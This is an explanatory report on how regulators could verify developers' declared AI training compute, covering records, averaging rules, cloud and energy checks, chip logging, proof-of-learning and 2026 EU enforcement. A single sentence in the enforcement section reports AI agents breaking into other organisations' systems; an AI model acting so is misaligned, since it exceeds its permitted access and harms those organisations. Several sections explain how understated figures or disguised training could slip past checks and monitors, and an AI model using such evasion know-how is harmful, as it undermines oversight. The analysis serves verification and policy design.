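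The register also lists the restarts that account for the last 2%. Pretraining ran for 1,000 hours on 8,000 processors and restarted 100 times after faults, repeating an average of ten minutes of work each time. Subtracting those roughly 17 hours makes the two totals agree at 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Real records would seldom match this closely, but an auditor could still check whether the known causes were large enough to explain the gap.

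With only the documentation form, the auditor would know much less. Using the total parameter count, they would calculate 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, which is ten times too high. The form might list the processor-hours as 4 × 10^5 H100-days. At 20–60% utilisation, which Erben and colleagues consider typical, the compute could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor could work out the number of active parameters from the field for generating text, but would have no independent measurement to compare with the result.

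### Averaging the two estimates

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and regulators to compare an average of the two with the threshold. They recommend the geometric mean in their main text but the harmonic mean in the annex of practical guidance. They don't explain the difference, and one may be a mistake.

The harmonic mean of two estimates *a* and *b* is 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*). It is always closer to the lower estimate than the geometric mean is, as this table shows in multiples of the lower estimate:

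| Larger ÷ smaller estimate | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.50 |

When the two estimates differ by the typical factor of 1.4, the choice between the harmonic and geometric means hardly matters, but it matters more when one estimate is badly wrong. The harmonic mean is always less than twice the lower estimate, so if either estimate is 5 × 10^24 FLOP or less, the mean stays below 10^25 however large the other is. A developer could therefore avoid the threshold by understating only one estimate. With the geometric mean, an estimate of 5 × 10^24 would keep the result below 10^25 only if the other were below 2 × 10^25.

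Averaging can also replace a correct figure with a wrong one. In the audit, the harmonic mean of the two original totals is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and the geometric mean is 1.03 × 10^25. Both put the model above the threshold, although according to the records it was below. An average is reasonable when nobody can explain the gap between the totals, but someone with good records usually can. The Commission hasn't adopted the proposal.

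### Models with several stages and owners

Something goes wrong in most long training runs, and the developer returns to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Suppose a run reaches 12 trillion tokens, the developer goes back to the checkpoint at 10 trillion, and the second attempt ends at 20 trillion. Adding up the logs gives 22 trillion tokens, 10% too many. Someone who found only the second log would count 10 trillion, half the right number. The register can prevent both mistakes if each entry records the checkpoint where the run started and the one where it ended.

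The same chain of checkpoints helps in counting the compute used for merged models. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base model only once, which requires knowing that the merged versions came from the same base.

Fine-tuning often changes only some of the parameters and leaves the rest frozen. Training then takes about 4 FLOP per token for each frozen parameter, instead of the 6 in the standard formula, because the computer doesn't calculate how to change it. If nearly all the parameters are frozen, the formula's estimate is about 50% too high, so the record for each stage should state which parameters the developer trained.

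For reinforcement learning, the developer needs separate counts of the tokens the model generated and the tokens it was trained on. Processors are usually less busy when generating text, so a single utilisation figure for generation and training would also be misleading.

Erben and colleagues propose letting developers leave smaller operations out of detailed tracking if those operations total less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. This would save work, but a developer that tracked 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP could have used just over 10^25 in total. The exemption might also cover entire stages of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that improved the model's reasoning.

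Some of the necessary records may belong to another company. If a developer builds a model from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train those weights toward the new model's total. The documentation form includes the names of base models but not their compute. A company that buys synthetic data generated by another developer's model can count the tokens it received, but may not know how many parameters were active or how many samples the seller discarded.

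The counting rule affects which figures the buyer needs. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer combines into one mixture-of-experts model. They suggest counting only the largest, which gives 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's wording suggests adding all ten, which gives 10^26. A register that lists each component's training compute separately would provide the figures needed under either rule.

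### How much detail to keep

In a cluster of 100,000 processors, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. That is more than 4,000 failures in 90 days, each of which may change which processors are working. Recording every processor's utilisation once a minute over the same period would produce about 13 billion readings. A company could easily store them, but a regulator would struggle to make sense of them.

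The researchers therefore suggest that regulators accept totals and averages, such as total running time and the average number of working processors and their average utilisation. But multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when the quantities are correlated. Suppose a run spends half its time on 100,000 processors at 30% utilisation and half on 50,000 at 50%. The averages are 75,000 processors and 40% utilisation, which multiply to the equivalent of 30,000 processors at full speed. The true average is 27,500, so the estimate is 9% too high.

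Under the Commission's guidelines, providers can avoid this by calculating each period separately and adding up the results. A daily summary for each run, with processor-hours, utilisation, number format and tokens, would be detailed enough for that calculation and for the audit above. At one line a day, the 1,000 hours of pretraining would take 42 lines. A single total for the project would not have shown the lost work or which stages repeated the forward pass.

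Computation is also difficult to measure when several programs share a processor, because its utilisation counter records only their combined use. If one program trains in 16-bit numbers while another generates text in 8-bit, the auditor can't tell which peak speed to apply. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format, which may overstate the total. Developers could avoid the problem by giving each activity its own processors, though this would be somewhat less efficient.

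Keeping records should add little to the cost of training. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to track its compute spending carefully already, though perhaps less formally than a regulator would want.

### Retention and trade secrets

Companies that sign the code of practice must keep each version of their documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This covers the completed form, but not necessarily the logs behind it. They also commit to protecting the information from "unintended alterations", but the commitment doesn't mention deliberate changes. A developer could make either kind of change to its logs detectable by storing a cryptographic hash of them with a third party when training ends. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but any later change to the file would change the hash.

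Ten years may be too short a time to keep the records for a base model. If a company released one in 2026 and another company built on it in 2035, the first company could delete its documentation in 2036, while the second would have to keep its own until 2045. The records for a base model should be kept as long as those for any model that contains its weights.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to detailed records than cost is. Erben and colleagues note that developers may regard architecture and dataset size as trade secrets, while hardware use is usually less sensitive. A regulator could therefore start with the hardware records and request the operation count only when a model is near a threshold or the records appear inconsistent.

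The EU rules already restrict access to developers' information. The AI Office must request it, give its reasons and keep the answers confidential. It can obtain training compute to two significant digits, while national authorities receive only the order of magnitude, which is too coarse to show whether a model near 10^25 FLOP is above or below that figure.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists expected compute and planned start and end dates among the things a company could publish or share with trusted partners before a large run. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged a competitive downside to discussing the company's training compute, but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret. Developers also have to state what a published figure covers. backslashN noted that it took a separate message to establish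 that Anthropic's upper limit included reinforcement learning.

A company that modifies someone else's model needs a lower limit instead, to apply the EU's one-third rule. The form doesn't give downstream companies the original figure. The code lets them request information they need to comply with the Act, but the original developer can still protect its trade secrets. If the developer stated only that training took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the other company would know it could use up to 10^25 FLOP without exceeding one third of the original compute, and the exact figure would stay secret.

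## How outsiders could check a declared figure

A developer writes its own records, so even complete records can support a false figure. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that policies in the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' self-reported figures. None of the three had an independent technical way to verify those figures.

An outsider needs to know whether the arithmetic is right, whether the records behind it are true, and whether the developer has left out a whole training run. Each kind of evidence answers only some of this:

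| Evidence | Is the arithmetic right? | Are the records true? | Is a run missing? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two estimates | yes | only if the false records conflict | no | about a factor of 2 |
| Energy use | no | yes, if the data come from someone else | no | about a factor of 2 |
| Cloud billing and workload data | no | yes | partly | upper limit |
| Registers of clusters and customers | no | no | shows who could have done one | upper limit |
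| Performance of the model | no | weakly | for released models | a factor of several |
| Whistleblowers | possibly | yes | yes | depends on what they know |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on H100 processors at 40% utilisation but declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

### Agreement between the two estimates

The easiest check uses documents the AI Office can already request. An auditor repeats the operation count and the hardware estimate, then compares them. The comparison exposes mistakes such as multiplying by the number of epochs twice. But if the developer in the example cuts its reported tokens and processor-hours by the same factor, the two estimates still match. Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison can't detect fraudulent reporting.

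They suggest that a more than tenfold gap between the estimates would be evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates usually agree to within a factor of about two. If both estimates meet the Commission's 30% margin, they can differ by a factor of at most 1.86.

The tenfold limit therefore leaves room for a large false statement. If one estimate is correct and the other is almost ten times too low, the developer passes the test. Whether the model also appears to be below 10^25 FLOP depends on how the regulator combines the two:

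| Figure the regulator uses | Largest true compute that could appear to be below 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Higher estimate | 10^25 |
| Geometric mean | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Harmonic mean | 5.5 × 10^25 |

A gap of more than ten times between the two estimates doesn't prove dishonesty. The listed figure for the 1989 zip-code network appears to be 23 times too high because of an ordinary mistake. It would make more sense for the regulator to ask for an explanation whenever the estimates differ by more than a factor of 1.86, since at least one must then be outside the 30% margin. A gap of any size should count against the developer only if the developer can't explain it from its records.

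### Energy use

Dividing a model's documented energy use by the power each processor draws gives processor-hours, which an auditor can put into the hardware formula.

The run in the example took about 21 million processor-hours. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run used about 29.5 gigawatt-hours. At the typical utilisation of 20–60%, a run using that much energy would perform between 1.5 and 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The declared figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would require a utilisation of only 12%, so the auditor would have good reason to doubt it.

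Smaller false statements would go undetected. If the true figure were 1.2 × 10^25, the energy used would still be consistent with the declared 9 × 10^24 at 30% utilisation, which is plausible.

The check also depends on who supplies the energy data. A developer that falsifies its processor-hours can falsify its energy use to match, so a reading from the electricity company or the data centre's owner is stronger evidence. However, a meter for a whole building also records the energy used by everything else there. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

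### Cloud billing and workload data

Many developers rent processors from cloud companies, which record the processor type, hours used and network connections for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. They are also harder for a developer to falsify, because another company keeps them.

In the example, the cloud company would have billed for at least 21 million processor-hours, while the declared figure accounts for only 6.3 million. The developer could reply that it used the other hours for experiments or to run models for customers. For this reason, Erben and colleagues say that cloud data give only an upper limit on the size of a training run.

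A cloud company could help check a declared figure by classifying the developer's work from its power use, network traffic and processor activity. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten network designs, though nobody was trying to disguise the work. Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much of it took place. And one company's records don't cover work that the developer did elsewhere or on its own hardware.

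### Registers of clusters and customers

If a developer never declares a model, there is no figure to check, so the regulator first has to find out who could have trained one. It could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as anti-money-laundering rules require banks to identify theirs. It could also keep a register of large clusters and their owners, based on public reports, compulsory disclosure and sales records from chip makers.

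Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. A register for the EU's threshold would have to include much smaller clusters. A cluster of about 3,250 H100s, with a peak of 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, can reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Under the same conditions, even a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about a third of the order's reporting threshold.

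Public information alone would leave most of the register empty. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists the large AI clusters that researchers could find worldwide and estimates that these make up 10–20% of total capacity. The list covers about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

The size of a cluster is also weak evidence of how much compute a particular run used. The same study found that the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the computing performance that the largest training runs required. A regulator can use a register to find out whom to ask, but not to work out how much compute they used.

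### Performance and whistleblowers

A regulator can test any released model and estimate its training compute from its scores, without help from the developer. Erben and colleagues suggest spot checks on models declared well below the threshold, and an investigation when a model performs unusually well for its declared compute. But such performance can come from unusually efficient training as well as from understated compute, so it can justify further questions but not a finding that the declared figure is false.

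An employee could reveal the true number of tokens or an undeclared run, which makes whistleblowers the only source in the table that could settle all three questions. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, along with complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on others' models. However, regulators can't rely on receiving such reports, and few employees may see the totals for every stage of training.

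### Logging on the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that would look for false records and missing runs together:

1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip saves a copy of the weights in its memory and records a hash of them.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every large run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints.
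3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcript that produced those weights.
4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that a developer can't keep some of them out of the sample.

A genuine transcript shows the size of the network and how much data it processed, so an inspector can calculate the training compute from it.

The number of inspections depends on what share of the chips a forbidden run would occupy. Take a developer with 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Using Shavit's assumptions, the calculation is:

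| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Compute used after the run passes the limit | at least 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-days needed at 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day | about 116,000 |
| Chips needed to do this in 30 days | about 3,900, or 3.9% |
| Share of those chips that saved a copy in that time | 95% |
| Chance that a random chip holds evidence | 3.7% |
| Chips to inspect for a 90% chance of finding one | 62 a month |

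The calculation assumes that chips run at full speed. At a realistic utilisation the run would occupy more chips and be easier to find.

The first row also shows why Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A copy saved before the run reaches 10^25 FLOP could also have come from a run that stopped when the copy was saved. To be equally sure of catching every run above 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to set their target at half that figure and inspect twice as many chips.

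Shavit estimates that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Staffing such a system is realistic, but Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the hardware for it did not yet exist. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt.

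A simpler method is for each chip to count its own operations. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters that do this, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. One proposed design for secure circuits would take up less than 1% of the chip's area. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started when that paper appeared in April 2026, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034.

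### Proving how a model was trained

Shavit's system works only if inspectors can tell a genuine transcript from an invented one. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier repeats the training between some of them. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier should arrive at nearly the same weights, though small differences in the hardware prevent an exact match. The verifier can only check a sample, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

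Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added a test that needs less computation in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A language model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than text it hasn't seen. The verifier can therefore take 1% of the data from each part of the transcript and check whether the model's predictions improved at the right checkpoint. An invented checkpoint doesn't show this pattern. Their method also requires the developer to derive the order of the data from the data themselves, which makes it very hard to construct a second transcript that ends in the same weights.

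The new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any repeated training. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about four days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. A regulator could afford this for a few models a year.

The experiments used far less compute than the EU threshold. The main one used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 8.8 billion training tokens, or about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which is about 1.5 million times below the threshold. Encouragingly, in tests on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters, the effect became stronger with size.

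The tests are better at detecting overstated training than understated training. A developer trying to stay under a threshold would hide data, and a verifier can't test a model on data it doesn't know about. Repeating a segment of the training run can reveal the extra training, but modest additions may go undetected. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training begins. This limitation matters more as developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

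### Hardware-backed checks in 2026

Recent work has focused on checking parts of a training run or recognising what a processor is doing. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how to repeat blocks of training inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that protects its contents even from the machine's owner. In *OVIG* (2026), an audit committee repeats parts of the later training that a company has outsourced, allowing for small differences between types of hardware. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that signs a record of each run as it happens, but so far only for simple prediction tasks on tables and images.

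Scale is the main obstacle to using secure hardware for a whole training run. According to Ansari, the H100's secure mode doesn't yet support work spread over several processors, while the largest models are trained on thousands.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a single H200 processor. A program learned what the current looks like during permitted work and raised an alarm when it looked different. Over 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Earlier classifiers, which learned from examples of training, were 97–98% accurate but did much worse against some disguises they hadn't seen, detecting only 43% in one case.

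The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one processor, but at the same rate a cluster of 10,000 would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The test network had only 168 million parameters. The monitor can also fail without warning if the operator interferes with the recordings it learns from. It does not count operations, so it could show that a cluster reserved for serving customers was training a model, but not whether that training had passed 10^25 FLOP.

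*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes. This could expose undeclared work inside a known data centre, but the paper does not cover how to find unknown ones.

### Jurisdiction and secrecy

Most of the evidence is outside the EU. Erben and colleagues say that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, but the share is probably much higher for large AI clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that, as of March 2025, the United States alone had about 75% of these clusters' performance, 17 times the EU's total, which would put the EU's share at only 4% or 5%. The paper's researchers found only a fraction of the world's clusters, but they think the shares are broadly right.

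The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The AI Office can therefore demand documents from an American developer. Its authority over an American cloud company that only rented out the processors is much less clear. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data and submit them as proof. This avoids the question of jurisdiction, but a developer that has declared a false figure is unlikely to take part.

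Cloud records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google. In that case, an outside auditor could examine the records on site. Ansari considers physical inspection feasible now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Verifying a transcript can require access to a developer's training data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest protecting these by running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and otherwise giving the verifier only hashes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors with secure access to information that companies don't publish. For a single disputed figure, having an auditor read the billing records and processor logs under a confidentiality agreement would be simpler than using cryptography or new chips.

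### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers and covered security risks and copyright. A provider that gives misleading answers risks a fine, so it has more reason to give an accurate figure in response to a formal request than in a voluntary disclosure.

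In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the requests after the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. None of these accounts mentions a check of training compute.

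The Commission could also restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, a spokesman said in September (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Draft procedural rules would let several kinds of investigative steps restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026). Companies could see the case file only through outside advisers, which would help protect other developers' secrets.

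New York's law is not yet in force. California doesn't require developers to declare their training compute, so a state official who suspected that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations would first have to obtain a figure to check.
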